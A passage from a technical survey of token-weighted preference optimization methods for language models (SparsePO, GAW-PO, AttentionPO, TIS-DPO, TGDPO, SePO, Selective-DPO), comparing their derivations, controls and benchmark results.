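At the start of training, the learned reward mask was zero for about 80% of the tokens in chosen answers. This share rose slightly and then fell steadily, in some runs to 20%. Christopoulou and colleagues suggest that the mask first covers the words most informative about sentiment and then more and more of the rest.

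The starting model wrote both completions in every pair, so μ and π_ref were the same. The results therefore say something about a policy that moves away from its reference, but nothing about text from other models. The remaining experiments include both situations:

- **Dialogue, answers from another assistant.** Pythia 1.4B, first fine-tuned on the chosen replies, averaged 5.7 on a set of reasoning and instruction benchmarks after DPO, 6.5 after MaPO and 6.7 with the single learned mask. Before preference training it had scored 7.2, so every method made it worse.
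- **Summaries, with human ratings.** On GPT-J 6B, the single learned mask gave summaries that were more relevant at a similar level of diversity. They did worse on a measure that combines diversity with faithfulness to the source.
- **Code, the model's own answers.** StarCoder 1B trained on its own programs, which unit tests had sorted into passing and failing. On the HumanEval benchmark, DPO solved 14.6% of problems on the first attempt and the learned masks 14.2% and 14.4%. With 100 attempts DPO led by more, at 46.3% against 42.7% and 44.5%.

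The paper's published version, from November 2025, reports win-rate gains of 10 percentage points for summaries and 3 for dialogue. The masks helped somewhat on other models' dialogue and not at all on most measures of the model's own code, which is not the pattern we would expect if the worry about foreign text were right. Christopoulou and colleagues attribute the code result to the task, since nearly every token of a program can affect whether it runs.

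A control experiment also casts doubt on how much the reference's hidden states contribute. On a 410-million-parameter Pythia model trained on a mixture of public datasets, the learned mask averaged 8.1 across the benchmarks, and a mask of random numbers between 0 and 1 averaged 7.5. But the learned mask's average ranged from 7.5 to 8.1 across five settings of weight decay, which keeps the mask's parameters small. At one of these settings, it scored just below the random mask.

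### Comparing gradients before training

GAW-PO, from October 2026, asks what else would change if training made a rejected token less likely. A rejected answer can contain correct facts and sensible formatting, and pushing these down may also make good answers less likely. Dutulescu and colleagues estimate this side effect from gradients on the starting model, in four steps:

1. For each chosen answer, they add up the gradients of its tokens' log-probabilities. They first divide each gradient by 2(1 − p), its size at the logits, so that a few surprising tokens don't dominate the sum.
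2. They average these sums over the dataset to get a general direction for chosen answers.
3. For each rejected token, they take the inner product of its gradient with the direction of its own pair's chosen answer, and with the general direction. The larger of the two is the token's score s_t.
4. They convert the scores into weights, w_t = σ( −s_t / the largest |s| in that answer ).

A high score means an update against the rejected token would also work against chosen answers, so the token gets a low weight. Chosen tokens always have a weight of 1.

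Step 4 limits each weight w_t to between σ(−1) = 0.27 and σ(1) = 0.73, because the scaled score lies between −1 and 1. Every rejected token therefore gets part of DPO's push, but none gets all of it. The heaviest token in an answer can count at most 2.7 times as much as the lightest. In the medicine example, weights equal to π_ref gave a ratio of 45.

The starting model's probabilities still affect the weights. A token to which the model gives a high probability has a small gradient, so its score tends to be close to zero and its weight close to 0.5. Only tokens with a low probability are likely to reach either end of the range. If a rejected answer from another model contains one very improbable token, that token's score can set the scale for the whole answer and push the other weights towards 0.5.

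In the paper's examples, the weights do respond to context. One prompt asks for a JSON array and no other text, and the marks that open a code block at the start of the rejected answer get a high weight. The same marks get a low weight in an answer to a prompt without that restriction. In a chemistry answer, the word "acid" gets a low weight where it is correct and a high weight where it is wrong.

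Computing full gradients for every token would take too much compute with a 7-billion-parameter model. Dutulescu and colleagues therefore attach a small adapter to the starting model and compute gradients only for the adapter's roughly 160 million parameters. They use the adapter only for this measurement, then train the full model. Computing the token weights took about 63 GPU-hours, compared with 40 for a training run, but further runs on the same data can reuse the weights.

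### A small gain at the usual β, a large one below it

The experiments start from the fine-tuned Olmo-3-7B Instruct model and use 209,000 pairs from its public preference dataset. The starting model averaged 39.86% over 11 benchmarks. With β = 0.1 and one pass through the data, GAW-PO raised the average to 41.99%, compared with 41.34% for TIS-DPO, the next-best method, and 41.02% for DPO.

Most of GAW-PO's 0.97-point lead over DPO comes from two benchmarks. It gained 4.4 points on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks, and 3.4 on LiveCodeBench, a programming test. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, it lost 3.5 points and fell below the starting model.

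The comparison is also uneven because GAW-PO used a learning rate five times as high as DPO's. When Dutulescu and colleagues varied β from 0.2 down to 0.002, they used the same learning rate for both methods, and the two performed similarly at the higher values of β. The learning rate may therefore account for much of the 0.97-point difference.

Lower values of β give stronger evidence. DPO did best at around 0.02 and lost almost all of its performance at 0.002. GAW-PO did best at 0.002, averaging 47.8%, which is higher than DPO achieved at any β.

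Two controls show how much of this comes from choosing the right tokens. One gives every rejected token a weight of 0.489, the average of GAW-PO's weights. The other draws each weight at random between 0 and 1 before training.

| Weights on rejected tokens | β | Average of 11 benchmarks | HumanEval+ | BIG-Bench Hard | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAW-PO | 0.1 | 42.0% | 73.5% | 49.8% | 70.4% |
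| GAW-PO | 0.002 | 47.8% | 75.4% | 67.8% | 76.6% |
| All equal to 0.489 | 0.002 | 45.7% | 62.4% | 65.0% | 76.7% |
| Random | 0.002 | 44.5% | 53.9% | 64.0% | 76.6% |

Equal weights already prevent the collapse and do better than GAW-PO at the usual β. Some algebra suggests why. Write R_w and R_l for the log-ratios of the chosen and rejected answers. With a weight w on every rejected token, the difference inside the loss is

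R_w − w R_l = w (R_w − R_l) + (1 − w) R_w.

The first term is DPO's difference, scaled down. The second depends only on the chosen answer and grows as that answer becomes more likely. Plain DPO can reduce its loss while both answers lose probability, but here a drop in the chosen answer's probability also lowers the second term, which pushes the loss up. In effect, halving the rejected weights adds some direct imitation of the chosen answers. When a stronger model wrote those answers, imitation alone might raise benchmark scores. The baselines do not include fine-tuning on the chosen answers alone, which would show by how much.

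The gradient-based weights score 2.1 points higher than equal weights on average across eleven benchmarks. More than half of this gain comes from HumanEval+, a programming test. The average gain on the other ten benchmarks is 1.0 point, and there is essentially no gain on mathematics. The programming result also depends on details of the method. When Dutulescu and colleagues replaced the general direction with two directions, each averaged over a cluster of similar chosen answers, the HumanEval+ score fell to 63.0%, about the level of equal weights. With four or eight clusters, it returned to 75.6%.

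### Do frozen weights go stale?

GAW-PO computes its weights once, on the starting model. As training changes the policy, the gradients change too, and a token that once supported good answers might stop doing so. Any harm from this should be greatest at β = 0.002, where the policy can move far from the starting model. At that value, the weighted difference between two answers' log-ratios would have to reach 1,000 before the pair's gradient factor fell from 0.5 to 0.119, so each pair's effect on training hardly weakens. GAW-PO did best at this value, and its frozen weights still outperformed both equal and random ones. This is good evidence that frozen weights can stay useful after the policy has moved away from the starting model.

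It is also evidence against the worry about text written by other models. According to *Olmo 3*, the Instruct model's preference data combine the Qwen3 pairs described earlier with pairs that a GPT model judged. Other models wrote at least the Qwen3 pairs, but the starting model's gradients were still informative on this dataset.

The Olmo team also deliberately widened the quality gap between chosen and rejected answers, after pairs from better models alone did not help. Rejected answers in such data probably contain many obvious errors, which makes the harmful tokens easier to find. The weights might work less well on pairs of nearly equal quality.

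Two features of the experiment also limit how much harm stale weights could do. Even if a token's score changed from one extreme to the other, its correct weight would change only from 0.27 to 0.73. By contrast, the π_ref weight for "not" was too small by a factor of 30 once the policy had learned the word. Training was also a single pass of about 1,600 updates, so it used each weight only once, and used many of them early, before they had gone stale. A second or third pass would test staleness better.

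Dutulescu and colleagues acknowledge that the policy's gradients change during training, but they did not try recomputing the weights and leave that as a possible extension. Their results show that weights from the starting model work better than no weights on this dataset, but not whether updated weights would work better still. A later section covers methods that update the weights as the policy changes.

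### Weights from a model acting as judge

AttentionPO, from Huang and colleagues, also fixes its token weights before training. It takes them from the starting model's attention as that model judges a pair of responses.

In principle, such weights are less likely to go stale. GAW-PO measures how an update would affect a particular model, so the correct weight changes with the model. But which words made one answer better than the other depends only on the pair, so it stays the same however far the policy moves. AttentionPO relies on the starting model's attention to identify those words, and Huang and colleagues note that researchers still dispute whether attention explains a model's output at all.

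The weights also vary far more than GAW-PO's. They average 1, but within a chosen answer from UltraFeedback their standard deviation is nearly 5, and the heaviest token typically has a weight of about 33. Training uses β = 0.005, so that token's log-ratio is multiplied by about 0.17, while the log-ratio of a token with a weight of 0.1 is multiplied by 0.0005.

As with SparsePO, a low weight means only a small penalty for departing from the reference policy. Huang and colleagues defend the strict penalty on important tokens. They argue that these tokens dominate the reward, so the policy can gain most by exploiting errors there, and a strict penalty should restrain it. This is a sensible argument for high-weight tokens, but it doesn't explain what keeps the policy from drifting on low-weight ones.

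They also prove a bound on how far their solution can be from the true optimum of the weighted objective. The bound is proportional to the square root of the largest deviation of any weight from 1. With a deviation of 32 and answers of about 270 tokens, it is informative only if no token's log-ratio exceeds about 0.00003, so the case for the method rests on its experimental results.

Those results include a direct test of whether the weights have to come from the model being trained. Huang and colleagues trained their Llama-3-8B base fine-tune on UltraFeedback with attention weights from the stronger Instruct model. Its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 21.6% to 27.0%, and its Arena-Hard score rose from 49.7% to 58.2%. When they instead trained the Instruct model with weights from the weaker base fine-tune, its AlpacaEval score fell from 60.8% to 48.5% and its Arena-Hard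 score from 52.1% to 45.7%. Plain DPO, which uses no such weights, had scored slightly higher than that on AlpacaEval and much higher on Arena-Hard.

In these experiments, the base fine-tune was not the best source of its own weights. The quality of the model supplying the weights mattered more than its closeness to the model in training. The two models belong to the same family and share a vocabulary, so weights may be harder to transfer between unrelated models.

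Attention may not be the best way to get importance weights from the judge model either. Huang and colleagues also prompted the Instruct model to divide each answer into short parts and rate the importance of each part from 1 to 5. The model often failed to reproduce the answers accurately, which left only about 10,000 of the 60,000 training pairs usable, so they trained for up to five passes instead of one to compensate. Training with these ratings scored 61.4% on Arena-Hard, compared with 52.1% for attention weights, but the win rate on AlpacaEval was slightly lower, at 58.0% compared with 60.8%.

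## Weights from the contrast between two trained models

Developers can also build models specifically to supply token weights. TIS-DPO, from Liu and colleagues, sets the weights by comparing a model that leans towards good answers with one that leans towards bad answers. A low probability alone therefore doesn't reduce a token's weight, whereas it does when the weight equals π_ref.

### An ideal dataset with equal rewards

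The derivation starts from noise in the data. If token rewards vary widely within an answer, a chosen answer can easily have a lower average reward than the rejected one. Liu and colleagues bound the probability of this, assuming token rewards are independent. If both answers have 100 tokens and their expected averages differ by 0.5, the probability is at most 0.21 when token rewards span a range of 4, and at most 0.002 when the range is 2.

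To avoid such fluctuations, they define an ideal dataset in which the next token has the same expected reward R* after every prefix. Chosen answers have a higher R* than rejected ones. Of all the distributions that meet this condition, they take the one closest to the real data in KL divergence. It has the form

ideal probability = real probability / w, where w = k × exp(c × r).

Here r is the token's reward, c controls how far the distribution shifts, and k makes the probabilities add up to one.

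For chosen answers c is positive, so the ideal dataset contains fewer high-reward tokens than the real one. Suppose two tokens with rewards of 1 and 0 are equally common after some prefix in the real dataset. With c = 1, the better token's share falls from 50% to 27% in the ideal dataset, so the expected reward falls from 0.5 to 0.27. To imitate the ideal dataset, training would divide each token's advantage by w. This has the same effect as multiplying the penalty coefficient β by w, so w multiplies the log-ratio in the final loss, and high-reward tokens in chosen answers get more weight.

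In theory, k and c depend on the prefix, but Liu and colleagues set k to 1 and set c to 1 for chosen answers and −1 for rejected ones. This gives up the property that defines the ideal dataset. If the two tokens had rewards of 3 and 2 instead, the same c would give an expected reward of 2.27, far from the 0.27 at the other prefix. The resulting simpler rule gives high-reward tokens more weight in chosen answers and less in rejected ones.

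### From two probabilities to a weight

Write π⁺ for the model that leans towards good answers and π⁻ for the other. TIS-DPO estimates a token's reward as log π⁺ − log π⁻, and clamping keeps the estimate between −0.5 and 1.5:

w = k × exp( c × clamp( log π⁺ − log π⁻ ) ).

Without the clamp, the weight would simply be π⁺/π⁻ in a chosen answer and π⁻/π⁺ in a rejected one. The table applies the formula to the medicine example, with assumed probabilities for "not", "the" and an opening "Great":

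| Token | π⁺ | π⁻ | Log of the ratio | After clamping | Weight if chosen | Weight if rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "not" | 0.30 | 0.02 | 2.71 | 1.50 | 4.48 | 0.22 |
| "the" | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 1.02 | 0.98 |
| "Great" | 0.05 | 0.10 | −0.69 | −0.50 | 0.61 | 1.65 |

The heaviest token in an answer can count 7.4 times as much as the lightest, compared with 2.7 times in GAW-PO. Weights can also reach 4.48 in chosen answers but only 1.65 in rejected ones. The controls for GAW-PO showed that such an imbalance can help even if the weights don't pick out the right tokens.

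Liu and colleagues build the two models in three ways:

1. They give the starting model two different prompts, for instance one that describes a harmless assistant and one that describes a harmful assistant. This needs no training.
2. They fine-tune one copy of the model on the chosen answers and another on the rejected answers, with three passes through the data.
3. They train one copy with DPO and another with DPO on swapped labels, with one pass each.

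The third method takes about three times the computation of plain DPO, including the final training run. In all three methods, the token weights stay fixed while the policy trains.

### A correction that ignores the trained policy

The weights correct the data towards the ideal dataset, not the trained policy, so they stay the same as the policy changes. In the medicine example, the importance ratio of "not" rises from 0.025 to 0.75 as training raises the word's probability from 0.02 to 0.6, but its TIS-DPO weight stays at 4.48.

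The correction towards the ideal dataset is also incomplete. Like the token ratio, it changes how often each token follows a prefix but not how often each prefix occurs. The proof that the estimate is unbiased therefore applies only to data that combines prefixes from the real dataset with next tokens from the ideal one.

### When the weight depends on the token

SparsePO's derivation assumes that a mask depends only on the prefix, so all possible next tokens share it. Liu and colleagues make the same assumption when they derive the best policy, but in a later step they let w depend on the token that appears in the data, as it does in their weight formula.

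This affects K, a term that the full TIS-DPO loss subtracts from each log-ratio ℓ. K is the average log-ratio over possible next tokens, with tokens drawn from the trained policy, which is the KL divergence at that position. The derivation treats βw(ℓ − K) as the token's advantage. Advantages average zero over the policy's own choices by definition, and βw(ℓ − K) does so if all tokens at a prefix share one weight.

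It fails if they don't. Suppose the next word can only be "not", with a weight of 4.48, or one alternative, with a weight of 0.61. The reference gives "not" a probability of 0.02, and the trained policy gives it 0.5. Then K = 1.27, and the formula gives an advantage of 8.72β for "not" and −1.18β for the alternative. These average 3.77β instead of zero.

Repeating the derivation with a separate weight for each token replaces K with a different average, in which each token counts in proportion to its probability times its weight. The advantages are then 2.08β and −2.08β, so the original formula more than doubles the gap between the two words. The corrected term would take little computation, because π⁺ and π⁻ already output a probability for every possible token. It would still leave a related problem when a chosen and a rejected answer begin with the same words, because the same token at the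 same prefix then gets two different weights, and no single policy can be optimal for both.

In practice, the subtracted term hardly matters. Removing it lowers the share of safe responses in the main experiment only from 96.7% to 95.3%. The case for TIS-DPO therefore depends on how well its weights work, and the derivation adds little support.

### Harmlessness, helpfulness and summaries

Liu and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter models on two public datasets of other models' answers. They gave the trained models harmful requests and used Llama Guard, a safety classifier, to judge the responses. The table shows the percentage judged safe. In the second row, the "best other baseline" is PPO, the usual reinforcement learning method with a separate reward model. In the other rows, it is KTO, which doesn't need answers in pairs.

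| Model and dataset | DPO | Best other baseline | TIS-DPO, prompts | TIS-DPO, supervised | TIS-DPO, forward and reverse DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B, PKU-SafeRLHF | 74.4% | 79.8% | 75.9% | 89.6% | 96.7% |
| LLaMA2-7B, Anthropic-HH | 56.7% | 71.2% | 55.9% | 81.4% | 92.6% |
| Mistral-7B, PKU-SafeRLHF | 81.2% | 85.5% | 80.1% | 93.6% | 98.7% |
| Mistral-7B, Anthropic-HH | 63.3% | 65.8% | 61.8% | 81.4% | 92.6% |

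Helpfulness did not suffer, as it would have if the model had scored well here by refusing everything. With forward and reverse DPO, a reward model scored the answers as slightly more helpful than plain DPO's in all four settings, most clearly for LLaMA2-7B on Anthropic-HH, where the score rose from 8.4 to 9.2. GPT-4 chose them over plain DPO's answers 79% to 85% of the time. Extra computation doesn't explain the lead, because three passes of DPO reached only 79.8% on PKU-SafeRLHF.

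TIS-DPO also improved results outside safety. On Reddit summaries with GPT-J 6B, both trained versions beat the baselines at every sampling temperature, and the version that takes its weights from forward and reverse DPO did better than the one that uses supervised training. On UltraFeedback with Llama-3-8B, the forward and reverse DPO version scored 7.3 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation, compared with 6.6 for plain DPO.

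The controls are less informative than they look. Setting every weight to 1 gave 74.9% safe responses on PKU-SafeRLHF, and random weights gave 21%. But Liu and colleagues drew the random weights from the range −0.5 to 1.5. If these values were used directly as weights, a quarter were negative and trained their tokens in the wrong direction. A better control would give all tokens in chosen responses one weight and all tokens in rejected responses a lower one. This would separate the effect of weighting particular tokens from the effect of the unequal limits on the weights.

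TIS-DPO also beat DPO in another group's comparison, though by a smaller margin. In *Token-Importance Guided Direct Preference Optimization*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025) report average scores across six benchmarks and three base models of 57.7 for DPO, 61.1 for TIS-DPO and 62.3 for their own method. They object that contrast weights become biased when the two models give inconsistent outputs. *PORT* (2026) adds that an extra model may misgeneralize.

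### Prompts work better on the model's own text

Prompt-based weights did slightly better than plain DPO in one setting and slightly worse in the other three. (The LLaMA2-7B figures are doubtful, because apart from the GPT-4 win rates they are identical to those for TDPO, a method without token weights.) Liu and colleagues attribute the weak results to the difference between the answers in the datasets and those the model would write. To test this, they had LLaMA2-7B write the data itself, using the harmless prompt for the chosen answers and the harmful prompt for the rejected ones. Prompt-based weights then led to 68.3% safe responses, compared with 49.8% for plain DPO, a much larger lead than the 1.5 points on PKU-SafeRLHF.

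This is some of the most direct evidence so far for the worry about text from other models. The starting model's own contrast was useful on text that model had written but nearly useless on other text. The two versions that use trained models do well on the public datasets, probably because those models have learned from the datasets' answers.

But the experiment changed two things at once, because the same prompts produced both the answers and the weights. π⁺ generated the chosen answers and π⁻ generated the rejected ones. The contrast therefore measures exactly how strongly a token suggests one prompt over the other, and the prompt alone determined the label. A cleaner test would have the model write both answers with an ordinary prompt and let a judge choose between them. Forward and reverse DPO still did better than prompts on the self-written data, with 81.3% safe responses.

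### Using the same labels twice

The supervised and DPO versions of TIS-DPO use the preference labels twice, first to build π⁺ and π⁻ and then to train the policy. This risks an error similar to maximization bias, the overestimation in Q-learning described earlier. In Q-learning, estimating the chosen action's value from separate data avoids the bias, because the errors in that estimate are unrelated to the errors that influenced the choice.

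Suppose every token in an answer is worth the same, and each estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1. The 30% of tokens with the highest estimates will appear to be worth 1.16 more than they are, on average. On new data, the same tokens would show no advantage.

Errors that agree with the labels are the most harmful. Suppose a judge mislabeled a pair, so the chosen answer is the worse one. Forward DPO makes the chosen answer's tokens more likely, and reverse DPO makes them less likely. If each run changes a token's probability by a factor of 2, π⁺/π⁻ is 4, and the final run gives the token a weight of 4. The policy then learns the mistake more strongly than under plain DPO. The high weight looks like separate evidence for the label even though it was derived from that label. Pre-DPO carries a similar risk for whole pairs.

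Liu and colleagues introduced clamping to reduce variance, but it also limits the effect of a wrong weight. When they set the limits to −4 and 8, which allow weights of almost 3,000, the share of safe responses fell from 96.7% to 91.8% and the win rate against DPO fell from 79.3% to 69.4%. The mistaken weight of 4 in the example is within the usual limits, however, so clamping would not change it.

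A more direct test swapped the labels of 20% of the training pairs. Plain DPO lost 9.2 points of safety, the supervised version of TIS-DPO lost 4.9, and the version using forward and reverse DPO lost 3.5. If the weights mostly repeated the errors of individual labels, TIS-DPO should have lost more safety than plain DPO. This is good evidence that random label errors do not compound much. Random errors are the easiest kind to overcome, though, because the other 80% of the labels contradict them. If judges consistently favored long or flattering answers, both models would learn that preference and the weights would reinforce it.

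Liu and colleagues also asked GPT-4 which words made an answer harmless, and checked how those words ranked among all the tokens by weight. On average they ranked at the 88th percentile with forward and reverse DPO, the 78th with supervised training and the 69th with prompts. This check doesn't rely on the preference labels, and it puts the three versions in the same order as the safety results. But it is fairly easy to pass, because any weight that favors content words over commas and articles would place such words above the 50th percentile.

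The weights tend to rise with position in long answers, both chosen and rejected. Liu and colleagues suggest that this happens because the models have more context later in an answer. Memorization could produce the same pattern, because a longer prefix identifies a particular training pair more precisely. Multiplying each weight by 0.995 for every earlier token, which leaves 37% of it at token 200, raised the share of safe responses from 96.7% to 97.9%.

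The cleanest way to measure the effect of reusing labels would be to split the data in half, train a pair of models on each half, and use each pair to weight only the other half. Comparing this with the usual procedure, at equal amounts of data, would show how much of the benefit or harm comes from using labels to help set their own weights.

### TGDPO: rewards from an earlier DPO run

*TGDPO* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) needs only one extra training run. It first trains a model with DPO and uses β times that model's log-ratio at each token as a reward r̂. It then starts again from the original model and trains it with tokens weighted by 1 + α r̂ in chosen answers and 1 − α r̂ in rejected ones, where α is a positive constant. This method also uses each label twice.

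Their derivation lets the weight depend on the token from the start. This leaves each pair with an extra term δ that is impractical to compute. They drop it on the grounds that it doesn't depend on π_θ. Since σ always rises with its input, adding a constant to that input can't change which policy maximizes σ.

That is true for one pair. But training minimizes an average over many pairs that share parameters, and a constant inside σ then changes how soon each pair loses its influence, as Δ_ref does in DPO. By the same argument, we could delete the reference from DPO, and Zhu and colleagues use this argument to derive SimPO's loss. Yet DPO did worse without the reference in the Mistral 7B experiment described earlier.

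The results are positive but depend on the setting. The table shows win rates without length control:

| Starting model and who wrote the answers | Benchmark | DPO | SimPO | TGDPO, DPO rewards | TGDPO, SimPO rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, own answers | AlpacaEval | 41.7% | 39.8% | 43.9% | not reported |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, own answers | Arena-Hard | 30.4% | 28.7% | 34.3% | not reported |
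| Llama-3-8B fine-tune, other models' answers | AlpacaEval | 9.9% | 16.4% | 12.8% | 26.9% |
| Llama-3-8B fine-tune, other models' answers | Arena-Hard | 10.2% | 21.4% | 13.8% | 25.3% |

On the model's own answers, the quality of the first run hardly mattered. Rewards from a DPO model that scored 34.8% on AlpacaEval still produced a final model that scored 42.8%. On other models' answers, replacing the DPO rewards with SimPO rewards more than doubled the AlpacaEval win rate. But Zhu and colleagues also changed α from 0.2 to 1.2 and the final run's β from 0.1 to 0.01, so the change in rewards may not explain the whole gain.

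The weights also seem too small to explain the gain. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the first run used β = 0.01 and the second used α = 0.5. By the formula, a chosen token that the first run made 15 times as likely gets a weight of 1 + 0.5 × 0.01 × ln 15, or about 1.014. With weights this close to 1, the loss is almost the same as DPO's at β = 0.1, the value used in the second run. Yet plain DPO scored 34.8% at that β, and TGDPO scored 43.9%. Either the rewards entered the loss on a larger scale than the formula implies, or much of the gain came from something else.

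TGDPO kept its 43.9% when training continued until the loss leveled off, whereas DPO fell to 30.7% and SimPO to 4.6%. This would be strong evidence that frozen weights remain useful, unless the weights barely differed from 1.

### SePO: a small model picks the tokens

*Selective Preference Optimization via Token-Level Reward Function Estimation* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses the contrast between two small models to choose which tokens to train on. The method, SePO, first trains a small model with DPO to produce an oracle. It scores each token by taking its log-probability under the oracle minus its log-probability under the small model before DPO. SePO keeps the highest-scoring 30% of tokens in each chosen answer and the lowest-scoring 30% in each rejected answer. It then trains a larger model to raise the average log-probability of the first group relative to the second.

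This loss gives all selected tokens equal weight and the others zero weight. It has no reference policy to limit how far the probabilities of either group move. The large model's starting probabilities don't affect the selection either, although the two models must divide text into the same tokens.

A TinyLlama oracle with 1.1 billion parameters was enough to help much larger models. These are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval after training on UltraFeedback:

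| Model in training | Before | DPO | SimPO | SePO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-Chat-7B | 5.4% | 7.8% | 13.6% | 14.4% |
| LLaMA2-Chat-13B | 8.4% | 13.7% | 16.4% | 17.5% |

SimPO is the fairer comparison, because its loss is closer to SePO's. Selecting tokens adds about one point over SimPO. SePO does worse in mathematics and coding, where it beat the other methods in only 40% of comparisons. Yang and colleagues suggest that skipping tokens breaks up the chain of reasoning that these answers need.

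As with AttentionPO, results depend heavily on the quality of the model that supplies the weights. A 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model trained with a 1.4-billion-parameter oracle had a win rate 9.2 points higher than one trained with a 70-million-parameter oracle. The smallest oracles gave most tokens similar scores, which left little basis for choosing among tokens.

The amount of data used to train the oracle also matters. In the main experiments, the oracle trained on all the pairs that later trained the larger model, so each label was used twice. Yang and colleagues also trained the oracle on random subsets, so that it scored some pairs it had never seen. If reusing labels did most of the harm, this should have helped. Instead, the 7-billion-parameter model's score fell from 14.4% to 13.7% when the oracle saw 70% of the data, and the model ended up worse than before training when the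 oracle saw less than half. The 13-billion-parameter model ended up worse than before training when the oracle saw less than 70%. A smaller dataset also makes the oracle less accurate, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of reuse, but it suggests that an inaccurate oracle is the greater danger.

Yang and colleagues also argue that an oracle trained on a random subset underestimates rewards on average. Even if this is true for each answer, it does not prevent errors in token selection, because SePO picks the tokens with the highest or lowest scores, and these scores are likely to contain the largest chance errors.

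SePO also helped when the training data was of lower quality than the model's own answers. Yang and colleagues trained LLaMA2-Chat-13B on HH-RLHF, an early preference dataset with relatively weak answers. The length-controlled win rate fell from 8.4% to 7.4% with DPO and to 7.5% with SimPO, but rose to 8.8% with SePO. On Arena-Hard, SePO raised the win rate from 12.0% to 13.6%, while DPO and SimPO lowered it. A model can therefore learn something from other models' poor answers if the oracle filters the tokens. Training on 30% of the tokens may also do less damage because it leaves out most of the text. Training on a random 30% would show how much the oracle's choice contributes.

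## A stronger reference that selects the tokens to train

SePO scores tokens once, with a small oracle, whereas Selective-DPO scores them with the reference policy, which can be much larger than the model being trained. Dong (2025), in *Not All Preferences are What You Need for Post-Training*, argues that a better reference will identify the important tokens more accurately.

### Scoring four tokens

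A token in a chosen answer gets the score

log π_ref − log π_θ,

and a token in a rejected answer gets the same difference with its sign flipped. Selective-DPO keeps the 40% of tokens with the highest scores and applies the usual DPO loss to their log-ratios alone. In effect, the token weights are 1 and 0. They aren't frozen, because the score contains the current policy.

The table uses the medicine example again, with a large model as the reference. "Bleeding" is the real danger of combining the two medicines. We assume that 40% of all tokens score above 0.5.

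| Token | Answer | Policy | Reference | Score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "not" | chosen | 0.02 | 0.30 | 2.71 | trained |
| "bleeding" | chosen | 0.10 | 0.04 | −0.92 | dropped |
| "safe" | rejected | 0.60 | 0.20 | 1.10 | trained |
| "always" | rejected | 0.05 | 0.15 | −1.10 | dropped |

The rule works well for "not", the word that decided the comparison. It drops "bleeding", another correct word, because the reference gives it a lower probability than the policy does. It also drops "always", an error in the rejected answer that the reference is more likely to make than the policy is.

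The reference's probabilities therefore act roughly as target levels. If the cutoff stays at 0.5, training raises the probability of "not" until it reaches 0.18, then stops training on that token. It would raise the probability of "bleeding" only if it fell below 0.024. In practice the cutoff moves, because the rule always keeps 40% of the tokens, even when few have high scores.

If the reference is the starting model, every score is zero at the first step, so the top 40% is arbitrary. After one update, the highest scores go to chosen tokens that have become less likely and rejected tokens that have become more likely. This selection could counteract likelihood displacement, and is the opposite of SparsePO's learned mask, which favors tokens already moving in the intended direction. But the scores reflect only what training has done, with no outside information about which tokens matter.

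### Distillation with a label attached

A separate reference brings in outside information, and the score is already used in on-policy distillation, where a student model writes an answer and a teacher model evaluates each token. Wei, Woo and colleagues (2026) note in *Compatibility Matters* that the usual update treats log π_T − log π_θ as the token's advantage, where π_T is the teacher and π_θ is the student. The update raises the probability of tokens to which the teacher assigns a higher probability than the student does, and lowers the probability of the others.

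When the reference is the teacher, this is Selective-DPO's score for a chosen token. The method favors chosen tokens that distillation would make more likely and rejected tokens that distillation would make less likely. Where the teacher disagrees with the judge's label, the method tends to skip the token in training. This protects the model from some bad labels, but it also prevents good labels from correcting the teacher's mistakes.

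### Results with small and large references

Dong trained models with 0.5 and 3 billion parameters on 80,000 pairs from a public dataset. The same-size references had already been through preference training. "Distillation" is an earlier method that transfers a larger model's preferences to a smaller one without Dong's token selection.

| Method | Reference or teacher | 0.5B: Arena-Hard | 0.5B: MT-Bench | 3B: Arena-Hard | 3B: MT-Bench |
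|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | none | 12.1% | 6.89 | 15.3% | 7.35 |
| DPO | starting model | 13.4% | 6.95 | 16.6% | 7.43 |
| Selective-DPO | same size | 14.5% | 7.04 | 17.9% | 7.54 |
| Distillation | 10B or 33B | 20.3% | 7.12 | 24.7% | 7.67 |
| Selective-DPO | 10B or 33B | 22.5% | 7.34 | 26.9% | 7.93 |

The larger reference makes a big difference. The smaller gaps are less certain, because Arena-Hard has 500 questions, which gives a score near 20% a sampling error of about 1.8 points. Still, these gaps are in the same direction at both sizes and on both benchmarks. Dong does not name the models, which makes the results hard to check, and reports that scores fell on IFEval, which tests how well models follow explicit instructions.

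Two further tests used the 0.5B model with the 10B reference. The first varied the share of tokens kept, and the second varied β:

| Share of tokens kept | Arena-Hard | β | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 18.7% | 0.001 | 18.6% |
| 40% | 22.5% | 0.01 | 22.5% |
| 60% | 20.9% | 0.02 | 21.8% |
| 80% | 19.3% | 0.05 | 19.7% |
| | | 0.1 | 17.9% |

### How much comes from selection?

Using the 10B model instead of the starting model as the reference changes two things at once, because the reference both selects the tokens and appears in the loss. Running DPO with the 10B reference on all tokens would separate the two effects, but Dong does not report this control.

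The other rows give a rough idea of how much the larger reference helps without token selection. Distillation without the selection rule achieves about three quarters of Selective-DPO's lead over DPO at both model sizes. Keeping 80% of the tokens gives 19.3%, and if the downward trend continued, keeping all of them would give about 18%. On that guess, the larger reference alone would account for roughly half of the nine-point gain.

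The low β, however, suggests that more of the gain comes from selection, because the 10B model should have little influence through the loss. At β = 0.01, a reference whose margin is 30 higher than the policy's raises a pair's gradient factor only from 0.50 to 0.57. Dong gives β only for Selective-DPO, so the DPO baseline may also have used a different value.

The same-size rows provide little evidence that selecting tokens helps. Pre-DPO uses the same kind of reference but keeps every token, and Pan and colleagues found that it changed DPO's Arena-Hard score by between −0.5 and +5.9 points across four models. Dong's gains of 1.1 and 1.3 points are well within that range.

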